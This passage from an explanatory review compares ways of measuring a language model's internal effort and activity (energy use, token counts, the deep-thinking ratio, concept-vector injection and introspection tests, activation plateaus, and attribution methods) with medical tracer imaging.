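The three simpler patterns cut the time for grouped multiplication by 16 to 39 percent compared with normally distributed weights. The result comes from one run with five timed repetitions per case, always in the same order. Tao and colleagues didn't record the chip's power or clock speed, so they couldn't identify the mechanism.

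Bit switching is a plausible cause. Chips have a power limit and slow their clocks to stay under it. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, give the approximate rule for a chip running at its limit:

running time ≈ energy needed ÷ power limit.

In one test by Liu and colleagues on an NVIDIA B200, a program that took 0.6 percent more clock cycles than another still finished 5.19 percent faster, because it used 5.6 percent less energy, which let the chip keep a higher clock speed. The program saved energy by moving less data, not by changing the values. If simpler weights also saved energy, the same effect could explain the B300 times. But Tao and colleagues don't know whether their short test reached the power limit, and they cite earlier A100 experiments in which different values changed the power by up to about 40 percent without consistently changing the running time.

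These results don't mean that a power meter can reveal what a model is thinking. A chip's total power doesn't show which part of a model caused it, and a commercial server usually processes many people's requests together. The B300 test also changed the weights, whereas only the activations differ between prompts. Two realistic sets of activations would probably differ much less than random numbers and zeros do. Even the two kinds of random weights in the grouped test differed by only 2 percent.

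Like activation size, energy use might change even when the network's computation does not. An engineer can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes. Since the A100's power use depended on how the numbers were arranged, the reordered network might use a different amount of energy.

### Counting the tokens a model writes

Total computation varies a lot in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Because each token takes roughly the same amount of computation at a given context length, the number of tokens is a reasonable measure of how much computation the answer took. Researchers often treat the token count as a measure of mental effort too.

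Some evidence supports this. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that de Varda and colleagues found that the token counts of the model DeepSeek-R1 tracked how long people took on seven kinds of reasoning task. The relationship can be weak, though. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), the correlation between token counts and human times across a set of puzzles was only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models.

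As brain cells use ATP, a by-product called adenosine builds up and makes people less alert, so adenosine indicates how much energy the brain has used. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) hypothesizes that reasoning models have a similar hidden signal, which falls from 1 to 0 by the end of the reasoning. Even if such a signal exists, it would indicate how much text remains to be written rather than energy use.

More tokens also don't reliably mean better reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on maths problems rose with the length of its reasoning up to a point, then fell considerably. In *DyCon* (2026), the correct answer typically first appeared between 33 and 43 percent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model. Some of the remaining reasoning may have been useful checking, but much of it was potentially redundant.

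### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, proposed measuring effort inside the model instead. They treat a token as having taken more effort if the model's prediction kept changing until the late layers. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in an answer.

1. For each token the model generates, they record the residual stream after every layer.

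2. They apply the model's final step, which turns a vector into probabilities for the next token, to each of these recorded vectors. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a provisional prediction at every layer.

3. They compare each provisional prediction with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

   divergence = H(average of the two predictions) − ½ H(final prediction) − ½ H(provisional prediction).

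H is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The divergence, measured in bits, is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common.

4. They find the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less, and treat the prediction as settled there.

5. If that layer is at least 85 percent of the way through the model, they count the token as a deep-thinking token. In a model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later.

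6. They divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by the total number of tokens in the answer.

Suppose the final layer is certain that the next token is "13". If an earlier layer gives "13" a probability of 20 percent, the divergence is 0.61, so the prediction hasn't settled. At 50 percent the divergence is 0.31, so the prediction has settled. The threshold is at about 30 percent, so a prediction can count as settled while the lens still gives most of the probability to other tokens. It also still counts as settled if a later layer moves away from the final prediction.

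Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on four sets of difficult maths and science questions, making 32 pairs. They collected 25 answers to each question, sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio, and calculated how strongly the ratio correlated with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was 0.687. For token count it was −0.594, so longer answers were wrong more often.

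The gap between those numbers makes the new measure look better than it is. Simply preferring shorter answers would give a correlation of +0.594. That rule had the wrong sign in three of the 32 pairs, while the deep-thinking ratio had the wrong sign in two, where its correlations were −0.192 and −0.657. On one benchmark, AIME 2024, preferring short answers did better, averaging 0.74 against the ratio's 0.45. Chen and colleagues object that reversing the token count is an after-the-fact adjustment with no theory of effort behind it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that their own measure captures effort.

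Using five groups also makes the individual correlations uncertain. A correlation across five points normally has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and only 12 of the 32 do, although Chen and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over 30 random seeds. Grouping hides how much individual answers vary and can confuse the quality of an answer with the difficulty of the question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses a stricter design for other measures of reasoning, comparing each answer only with other answers to the same question.

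In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues did compare answers to the same question. They generated 48 answers, kept the half with the highest deep-thinking ratio in the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, this method scored 94.7 percent on AIME 2025 and needed about half as many tokens as a vote among all 48, which scored 92.7 percent. The ratio therefore seems useful for choosing answers, though the gain in accuracy is less than one question on a 30-question exam.

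### Does a late prediction mean more work?

Without early exit, every token passes through all the layers even if its prediction settles early, so the deep-thinking ratio doesn't measure how much computation a token received. In a lay summary of *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen and colleagues compare the layers to the floors of a building and suggest that the model settles its predictions for easy words on the ground floor. Those words still pass through every floor above and take as much computation as hard ones.

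The proportion of deep-thinking tokens can also fall when the model does more work overall. In one example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B answered the same geometry problem twice. The correct answer had 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0 percent (about 710) were deep-thinking tokens. The wrong answer had 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9 percent (about 3,850) were deep-thinking tokens. Setting the model to a higher reasoning level also lowered the proportion while accuracy improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its work over more tokens, and they warn that the proportions may not be comparable between models or settings.

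The result also depends on the measure used to compare the predictions. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the correlation with accuracy was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.698 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the Kullback–Leibler divergence's instability when early predictions are spread over many tokens.

More fundamentally, the logit lens may misread the early layers because it applies the model's final step to vectors that the model hasn't finished preparing for it. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may not show up as a likely token. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that at layer 6 of a small model, the lens may extract relevant information without precisely reflecting the computation. The lens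 also tends to rank rare tokens first in early layers, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) concludes that those readings are hard to trust.

Gu and colleagues show how much the choice of readout can matter. Their method passes a layer's vector through the model's remaining layers while restricting how much information it can gather from earlier tokens. In two small models, the resulting readings agreed with the model's top choice over the last 81 to 82 percent of the layers on average, compared with at most the last 11 percent for ordinary lenses. The same predictions would appear to settle early with Gu and colleagues' method and very late with ordinary lenses. They didn't test the deep-thinking ratio, and their method has an advantage because it uses the later layers.

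Late changes may also have little to do with solving the problem. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about families and asked how two people were related, which required combining 2 to 10 relationships. In some larger models, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for the easier stories, which supports a link between depth and difficulty. Most smaller models showed little difference. But in nearly all the models, the last few layers made the family words less likely. Curth and colleagues suggest that these layers may be adjusting the model's confidence. Such an adjustment could make a token settle late even if the model had found the answer much earlier.

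No other group appears to have published a direct replication of the deep-thinking ratio. The closest work, *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026), proposes a rival measure of how far the residual stream moves from one generated token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change it most. In reasoning models working on maths and science, correct answers usually had larger movements than wrong ones, but the difference was much smaller for subjects that depend on knowledge, such as history and law. Token count remained a competitive predictor. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Furuya and Tanimura also compared answers of similar length. In the one model and one maths benchmark they tested this way, their measure still helped to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

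## What happens when a small signal is added to a network?

Activation sizes, energy use and token counts all come from watching a network run, with nothing added to it. The nearest counterpart of a tracer dose is injection, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations partway through a run:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the residual stream at some layer and token, v is the added vector, α is a number that sets the strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. If h is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, the next layer receives (3.5, 4).

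The vector usually stands for a concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, record a model's activations on a prompt about a concept such as bread and subtract its activations on a neutral prompt. The difference should resemble what the network produces by itself when it reads about bread. This resemblance makes the vector a little like FDG, but the vector has no lumped constant.

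The dose also lacks a standard unit. Lederman and Mahowald multiply the difference vector by α without rescaling it first. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, first scale the vector to a length of 1. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, set the dose as a fraction of the stream's length at that point, much as the SUV divides by body mass. A strength of 5 can therefore be a large dose in one study and a modest one in another. The relative measure is probably the most meaningful, because normalisation makes the effect of an addition depend on its size relative to the stream.

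### Running the same input twice

One clear advantage of injection over medical imaging is that it allows a more controlled comparison. To compare a brain with and without a task, Blazey and colleagues had to scan people on different days, and a person's alertness can change from one day to the next. A researcher can run the same text through a network twice, with and without the injection. Because a network with fixed weights keeps nothing from its previous run, every difference between the two sets of activations comes from the injection.

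Zou and colleagues compare pairs of runs on the same prompt, which contains ten labelled tokens. In the injected run, they add a concept vector at one of these tokens, and in the clean run they add nothing. The model has to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The researchers look only at its scores for the first token of the answer, while the two runs still have the same text. Once the model writes a different word in one run, later differences may come from the words.

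Hahami and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to follow an injected vector through Llama 3.1 8B. The part of the difference along the injected vector shrank roughly exponentially over the following layers. The curve looks like that of a tracer washing out of tissue, but layers can only add to the residual stream, so later layers must have added something in the opposite direction.

### A dose of zero

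Dividing the change in the output by the dose gives the response per unit of dose. Suppose part of a network squares its input, which is 3. Adding a dose of 0.1 raises the output from 9 to 9.61, or 6.1 per unit. Adding 0.01 raises it to 9.0601, or 6.01 per unit. As the dose shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches 6, which is the derivative at 3.

A program can find the derivative without injecting anything. In forward-mode differentiation, every number carries a second number, a tag, which records how fast the first would change if the input changed. When the network adds two numbers, the program adds their tags. When it multiplies two numbers, a and b, the rule is

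tag of the product = (tag of a × b) + (a × tag of b).

An input of 3 with a tag of 1 therefore gives a square of 9 with a tag of 3 + 3 = 6. The values never depend on the tags, so adding tags doesn't change what the network computes. The final tag is also exactly proportional to the starting tag, so a starting tag of 2 gives 12 and a starting tag of a million gives six million. FDG uptake, by contrast, is proportional to the dose only while the dose is tiny.

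A tag is thus more passive than any real tracer, but it reports only the slope at one point. Consider a part of a network that computes

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If x is 3, a small change in x doesn't affect the output, so the output's tag is zero. But setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so the output depends entirely on x even though the derivative at 3 is zero.

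Hexokinase, the enzyme that traps FDG, saturates in a similar way, but a PET scan can still measure how fast it works. In the earlier example with 1 millimolar of glucose, the enzyme ran at 95 percent of its maximum speed. The slope there is only 0.05 ÷ 1.05², or about 0.045 of the maximum per millimolar. Multiplying that slope by the amount of glucose would attribute only 4.5 percent of the maximum speed to glucose, instead of 95. FDG avoids this error because the scanner counts only the labelled molecules. An activation has no labelled part, so if a researcher adds 0.1 to an activation of 3, the next layer receives 3.1, with nothing to distinguish the 0.1 from the rest.

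### Activation plateaus

Trained language models often have such flat regions. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, July 2024) describes experiments on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The researchers turned the residual stream vector near the start of the network towards a random direction, keeping its length the same. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. A turn of that size moves the tip of the vector by 68 percent of its length, which is very large by the standards of a tracer dose. When the researchers started from random artificial activations with realistic averages and correlations, the predictions began to change immediately.

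Heimersheim and Mendel proposed that the network was correcting errors. If features share neurons through superposition, each active feature slightly disturbs the others, and the network needs some way to keep this interference from building up. A random push spreads over many features and may leave each below the level at which later layers respond. They also found that pushes towards other real activations took effect sooner than random ones, but by September 2024 Heimersheim had become less confident in that result because of problems with the baseline.

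Networks with random weights are a good null model here, and *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found no stable regions in them. The regions appeared during training, and their boundaries sharpened with more training and in larger models. The plateaus are therefore learned, rather than an automatic result of the transformer design.

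In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus to the feed-forward parts of GPT-2 Large. They gradually changed the activations for one prompt into those for another. For some pairs of prompts the output changed steadily, while for others it hardly changed except for a jump partway through. Each layer made the flat stretches flatter and the jump steeper. Holding the feed-forward outputs constant removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The derivatives of the feed-forward parts were small on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary between plateaus, so a passive tag would give a very weak reading over most of the path.

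In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the error-correction idea more directly. If a network corrects errors in this way, it should respond more readily to a push along one feature than to an equally large push spread over two. To find directions that might be features, they averaged the differences between at least 30 pairs of matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They turned the stream at layer 2 of Google's Gemma-2-9B towards each direction and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The angle at which the effect passed a set threshold marked the edge of the plateau. They then repeated this for mixtures of two directions and fitted the edge to the equation

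aᵖ + bᵖ = 1.

Here a is the push along the first direction, as a fraction of the push needed to leave the plateau along that direction alone, and b is the same for the second. If p is 2, only the total size of the push matters. If p is greater than 2, a mixed push has to be larger than a pure one to leave the plateau. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation implies that it must be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is listed in the last column below.

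| Kind of direction | Average p (95% confidence interval) | Extra push an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched sentences | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
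| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The likely features all scored above the controls, and the result for matched sentences held in five other models. The measured effect is small, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is probably larger, because their directions only approximate the real features. In a toy network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately off.

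They also say that the plateaus might instead arise because the network has simply learned to be robust, or because it pulls any unusual activation back towards the kinds that real text produces. A high p isn't enough to identify a feature, since their preliminary searches for directions with the highest p found some that didn't behave like features.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) favour the view that activations from real text lie inside many neighbouring basins, and that later layers draw nearby activations inwards. When they gave three models artificial activations, the vectors at first tended to shrink from layer to layer, whereas natural ones grow, but after more layers they behaved increasingly like natural ones. On this view, a large injection works by moving the activation across a boundary into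 another basin.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this by adding a vector that makes a model switch from English to Chinese. With the best single strength for all tokens, 8.2 percent of the next tokens on unfamiliar web text were still not Chinese, excluding tokens such as punctuation that could belong to either language. When they chose the strength for each token so that the activation landed in the middle of the next basin, the figure fell to 6.6 percent. This modest improvement suggests that a fixed strength is sometimes too low or too high.

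### Too small or too large?

Plateaus make it hard to use an injected signal as a tracer. Later layers may suppress a signal small enough not to disturb the network, while a signal large enough to get through may change the computation it was supposed to reveal.

Even a small dose can have a measurable effect, because a researcher can run the network with and without it and detect tiny differences between the runs. In the example that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim show in detail, pushes along two likely features had a larger median effect than random pushes at every angle, including angles well inside the plateau. Small doses therefore carry some information about which directions matter.

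Researchers can't predict the effect of a large dose from the effect of a small one. On a plateau, if the boundary lies between 5 and 50 degrees, multiplying the response to a 5-degree turn by ten would badly underestimate the response to a 50-degree turn.

Large doses have a more serious problem because they can act like a drug, changing the activity that a tracer is meant to measure. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and injected a refusal vector only at the first token of the answer. The model refused to answer, and the activations for the following tokens also fell in the refusal basin. The experiment shows that this vector can cause a refusal, but it reveals little about how the model normally explains the colour of the sky.

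### Asking the model about the dose

Some researchers use the model itself as the detector. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make the signal for each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average for other words. The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the answer.

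An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection before using the concept's word, and identified the concept correctly. Another Claude model graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when Lindsey injected the vector about two thirds of the way through the layers at a strength of 2 or 4, but it still succeeded in only about 20 percent of trials. Without an injection, the publicly released models made no false claims in 100 trials.

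The model's response depended heavily on the strength of the injection. At low strengths, the model usually denied any injection. At intermediate strengths, it sometimes denied an injection in words that the injection had clearly influenced. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths, it talked about the injected concept without reporting an injection, and at still higher strengths it produced garbled text.

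Both the kind of vector and its size mattered. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. The negative of a concept vector worked about as well as the original at strength 4, although the words the model named followed no obvious pattern.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Gemma3-27B's outputs included a claim of detection for 10.8 percent of injections at strength 2 and about 39 percent at strength 4. Doubling the dose more than tripled the rate of these claims, so the rate isn't proportional to the dose even in the range where the method works.

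### Injections that make a model say yes

To test whether an injection might make the model answer "yes" to anything, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Llama 3.1 8B failed the same test. Hahami and colleagues compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as possible next tokens. A strong injection at the first layer raised "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when they asked about an injection, and by 3.22 when they asked control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. Without the control questions, the model would have appeared to detect the strongest injections with 97 percent accuracy. A tracer would be useless for measuring activity if it changed the scanner's readings in this way.

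Hahami and colleagues then set two tasks that the model couldn't solve through a general bias towards "yes". When they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which, the model was right up to 88 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. When they injected vectors into two sentences, at strengths of 3 and 7, it picked the stronger injection up to 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. So the small model's answers depended on the location and strength of the injection, even though its yes-or-no answers were uninformative. Both abilities disappeared when they injected in later layers.

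These best cases come from a narrow range of settings. When a later paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), averaged its results over all the layers and strengths it tested, a model of the same size found the right sentence only 16.8 percent of the time. Training on examples of the task raised this to 28.3 percent, and raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights from 9.6 to 60.6 percent. The result therefore depends on the detector's training as well as on the dose.

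Results for larger open models seem to fall between Lindsey's result and the complete failure of the small model. Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen claimed to detect 53.9 percent of injections and Llama 31.7 percent, and neither claimed to detect an injection when there was none. These rates exclude incoherent answers, which were very common at some layers and strengths.

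Lederman and Mahowald also used stricter controls than earlier studies. At many layers, an injection made the models as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that they had. Even at one of the better layers, in 29 percent of trials Qwen said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injection into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the effect remains after these controls.

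### Does the answer depend on what was injected?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model might detect that its activations are unusual without having any information about the concept. They base this partly on the models' wrong guesses. Qwen claimed a detection but named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 percent of those guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses also came earlier than correct ones, about 12 words into the answer.

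In another test, the injection stopped just before Qwen began to answer. Qwen claimed to detect injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. This suggests that many correct answers in the usual design occur because the injection keeps pushing the model towards words about the concept while it writes.

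In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more information about an injected concept than this account might suggest. They injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a fixed conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the only remaining trace was in the stored results that attention uses to retrieve information from earlier tokens. When the model was asked to choose the concept from a list, its provisional predictions near the last layer carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the right choice. The model nearly always identified programming, but never cats or bread.

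The best figure comes from one of 24 prompts, and the researchers read it from an internal layer with the logit lens, not from the model's answers. Lederman and Mahowald also object that the design doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to mention it. The two studies are compatible if a trace of the concept remains in the network but has little effect on the model's answer about whether an injection took place.

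Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that the effect of an injection can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt explained how a model could have access to its earlier activations, the same dose raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. In both cases the signal was much stronger a few layers before the end, and the last layers weakened it. A dose that seems not to affect the answer may therefore still have a large effect inside the network. It is less certain that the effect is specific to questions about injection, because under some prompts the injection changed the answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than the answers about injection.

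### How a dose becomes an answer

Macar and colleagues traced the response in Gemma3-27B using transcoders, which replace the model's feed-forward layers with versions that are easier to interpret. They found a group of "gate" features that promote the answer "No". These features are most active when nothing is injected, and their activity falls as the injection gets stronger in either direction along the vector. Hundreds of thousands of other features, in slightly earlier layers, respond more strongly as the injection grows. Each has a preferred direction, and together they suppress the gates.

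The earlier features therefore give a graded response, while the final answer behaves more like a switch. When Macar and colleagues reset the top gates to their values from a run without injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model could not detect injections. Its output indicated an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one.

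Zou and colleagues also found two stages, but in the attention heads. In three smaller models, a set of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which token it named. They tested this division with activation patching, in this case replacing the outputs of chosen heads with those from another run. When the 32 heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one token and the later heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another, the model named the second token in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the first in 3 to 5 percent.

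The two studies may differ on which parts matter because they injected the vector at different tokens. Macar and colleagues injected it at every token from the question onwards, including the one where the answer starts. Zou and colleagues injected it at a single earlier token, so attention had to carry the information forward.

Zou and colleagues also found that the size of the dose explains little of why models locate some concepts better than others. They compared well-located and badly located concepts at the same layer and strength. In the first set of heads, the main change in the keys, the vectors that attention compares with its query, was only 8 to 22 percent larger for the well-located concepts. But the query responded to that change 20 to 80 percent more strongly, because the query and the change were better aligned. With random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors,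 the models did worse than chance at finding the altered token.

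## Can contributions inside a network be added up like tracer in tissue?

Fluorine-18 atoms move between blood and tissue, leave the body in urine or decay, but they never multiply. The amounts everywhere they went, corrected for decay, must therefore balance the injected dose. For example, an hour after an injection of 245 megabecquerels, about 168 should remain across the body and urine. If measurements of both come to only 150, the other 18 are somewhere the researcher hasn't looked, perhaps under the skin where the needle went in. The compartment model relies on the same balance.

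Information in a network has no such balance. An attention head can copy a name from one token to a hundred later ones, and the original stays where it was. A late layer can erase what an early layer wrote, as happens with massive activations. A neuron can also combine two signals into a result that neither would have produced alone.

The residual stream does contain one real sum, because the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers added. But in this sum, each addition is credited only to the layer that made it, even if it depended on what earlier layers added. If an early layer adds "Texas" and a late layer uses it to add "Austin", the late layer gets all the credit for "Austin". To give earlier parts of the network a share, researchers need a rule for dividing the credit, and they call the result an attribution.

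### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed one such rule, integrated gradients, in 2017. It compares the actual input with a baseline, such as an input of all zeros. A program moves every input from its baseline value to its actual value, all at the same pace, and records the gradient for each input along the way. Then

share of an input = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient along the path.

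At each tiny step, the output changes by the sum of every input's gradient times the size of its step. Adding up all the steps gives the whole change, so

sum of the shares = output for the actual input − output for the baseline.

This property is called completeness. It corrects the main failing of a derivative used as a passive tag, which read zero for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) when x was 3. As x goes from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages ⅓. The share is 3 × ⅓ = 1, the full change in the output.

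### One half each for OR and AND

Contributions can add up to the correct total without showing how the inputs work together. Take two inputs, a and b, both set to 1, with a baseline of 0 for each. The functions OR (a + b − ab) and AND (ab) both give 1 for the actual inputs and 0 for the baseline.

If a drops to 0, OR still gives 1 because b is enough by itself, but AND gives 0 because it needs both inputs. The effects of removing each input therefore add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND, although the output to be explained is 1 in both cases.

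Integrated gradients always gives a total of 1. When both inputs have reached a value t on their way from 0 to 1, the gradients for a are

OR: 1 − b = 1 − t

AND: b = t.

Both average ½ over the path, and the same goes for b. Each input gets one half whether it was dispensable or essential.

Completeness doesn't even require the split to be equal. If the program changed a first and b second, all of the change in OR would be attributed to a and all of the change in AND to b, and the contributions would still add up to the total change in each case. The split also depends on the baseline. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, OR doesn't change, and the whole change in AND is attributed to b.

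Some researchers use the sum to test whether an attribution is faithful to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods built to satisfy completeness pass this test trivially.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. The program gives the output's score to the last layer as "relevance", and each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed it:

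relevance passed to an input = unit's relevance × (that input's contribution ÷ sum of all contributions).

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 10, and its two inputs contributed 8 and −3, for a sum of 5. The rule gives the first input 16 and the second −6, which add up to 10. Applying the rule at every layer conserves the total relevance. But relevance can be negative, whereas no pool in tissue can hold a negative amount of tracer.

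The rule needs adjusting wherever a network does more than add. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step as constants, fixed at their values in the run. Products need another convention. If a network multiplies 3 by 4, multiplying each number by its gradient credits 12 to each, or 24 in total. Arora and colleagues apply the "half rule", which halves each credit to 6, so the total is 12. Giving 9 to one and 3 to the other would also add up to 12. For OR and AND, the half rule agrees with integrated gradients. In OR, each input gets 1 for its own term and loses half of the product, which leaves ½.

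Arora and colleagues tested their scores on Llama 3.1 8B, using incomplete sentences such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are", not "is". They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Their method mostly did better than integrated gradients and needed one backward pass through the network instead of ten.

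That comparison provides little evidence about the balanced form of integrated gradients, because the version described moves one neuron at a time and leaves the others at their actual values. That version would give each input 0 for OR and 1 for AND. The test also measures the neurons' effect as a group. It shows that the method found the right neurons, but not that it credited each with the right share of the output. A neuron credited with 30 percent might have contributed only 10 percent.

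### How an attribution graph balances

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws attribution graphs using the cross-layer transcoder that Kahn compared to an fMRI scan. These graphs show how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt.

They first build a replacement model, in which the transcoder's features replace the feed-forward parts. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. In an 18-layer model, the replacement with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half the prompts. The test left out easy tokens, those the original predicted with at least 80 percent confidence.

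To study one prompt, the researchers then patch the replacement so it matches the original exactly. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation divisors from the original's run and freeze them. Wherever the transcoder gets a feed-forward output wrong, they add the difference as an error node. If the original produced 10 and the transcoder produced 8, the error node supplies 2. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the patched model behaves identically to the original, but only on that input, because other inputs would produce different errors.

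With everything else frozen, features affect one another only through sums, up to the threshold at which each feature switches on. An arrow in the graph therefore has a simple value:

arrow from one feature to another = first feature's strength × weight of the connection.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives an input of 4 from features for Texas, 3 from features for naming a capital, −1 from other features and 2 from error nodes. These contributions add up to 8, which is exactly the feature's input in that run.

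Error nodes make the sums in an attribution graph balance, however poor the transcoder is. Nothing points into an error node, so a path traced back to one stops there. When a tracer account is 18 megabecquerels short, the shortfall is evidence of a mistake. In an attribution graph, the error nodes already account for the shortfall, so researchers have to check how large those nodes are.

### How much do the graphs account for?

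*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores that Ameisen and colleagues use for this. The completeness score is the fraction of the nodes' input that comes from features or input tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. It is different from the completeness of integrated gradients. The replacement score is the fraction of paths from the input tokens to the output that avoid error nodes, with more weight on stronger paths.

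In one example graph built with cross-layer transcoders, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower because errors compound along a path. If a fifth of the input at every step came from errors, 64 percent would be error-free after two steps and 41 percent after four. Cross-layer transcoders have higher replacement scores partly because their paths are shorter.

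A score of 0.80 can't be read as the graph explaining 80 percent of the output, because the researchers change the arrows' values before calculating it. They drop the minus signs (or set the negative arrows to zero), then scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. With the minus signs dropped, arrows of 5 and −4 would count as 56 and 44 percent of the input, although together they supply only 1.

Full graphs can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune them. For one prompt asking for an acronym, the default pruning reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

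Another limit is that people have to interpret the graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they found only a small part of the mechanism. In one case where the method failed, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

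A replacement that imitates the model more closely doesn't necessarily explain it better. In a joint replication report with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations fine-tuned a set of transcoders for GPT-2 so that the replacement's predictions came closer to the original's. The gap between the predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

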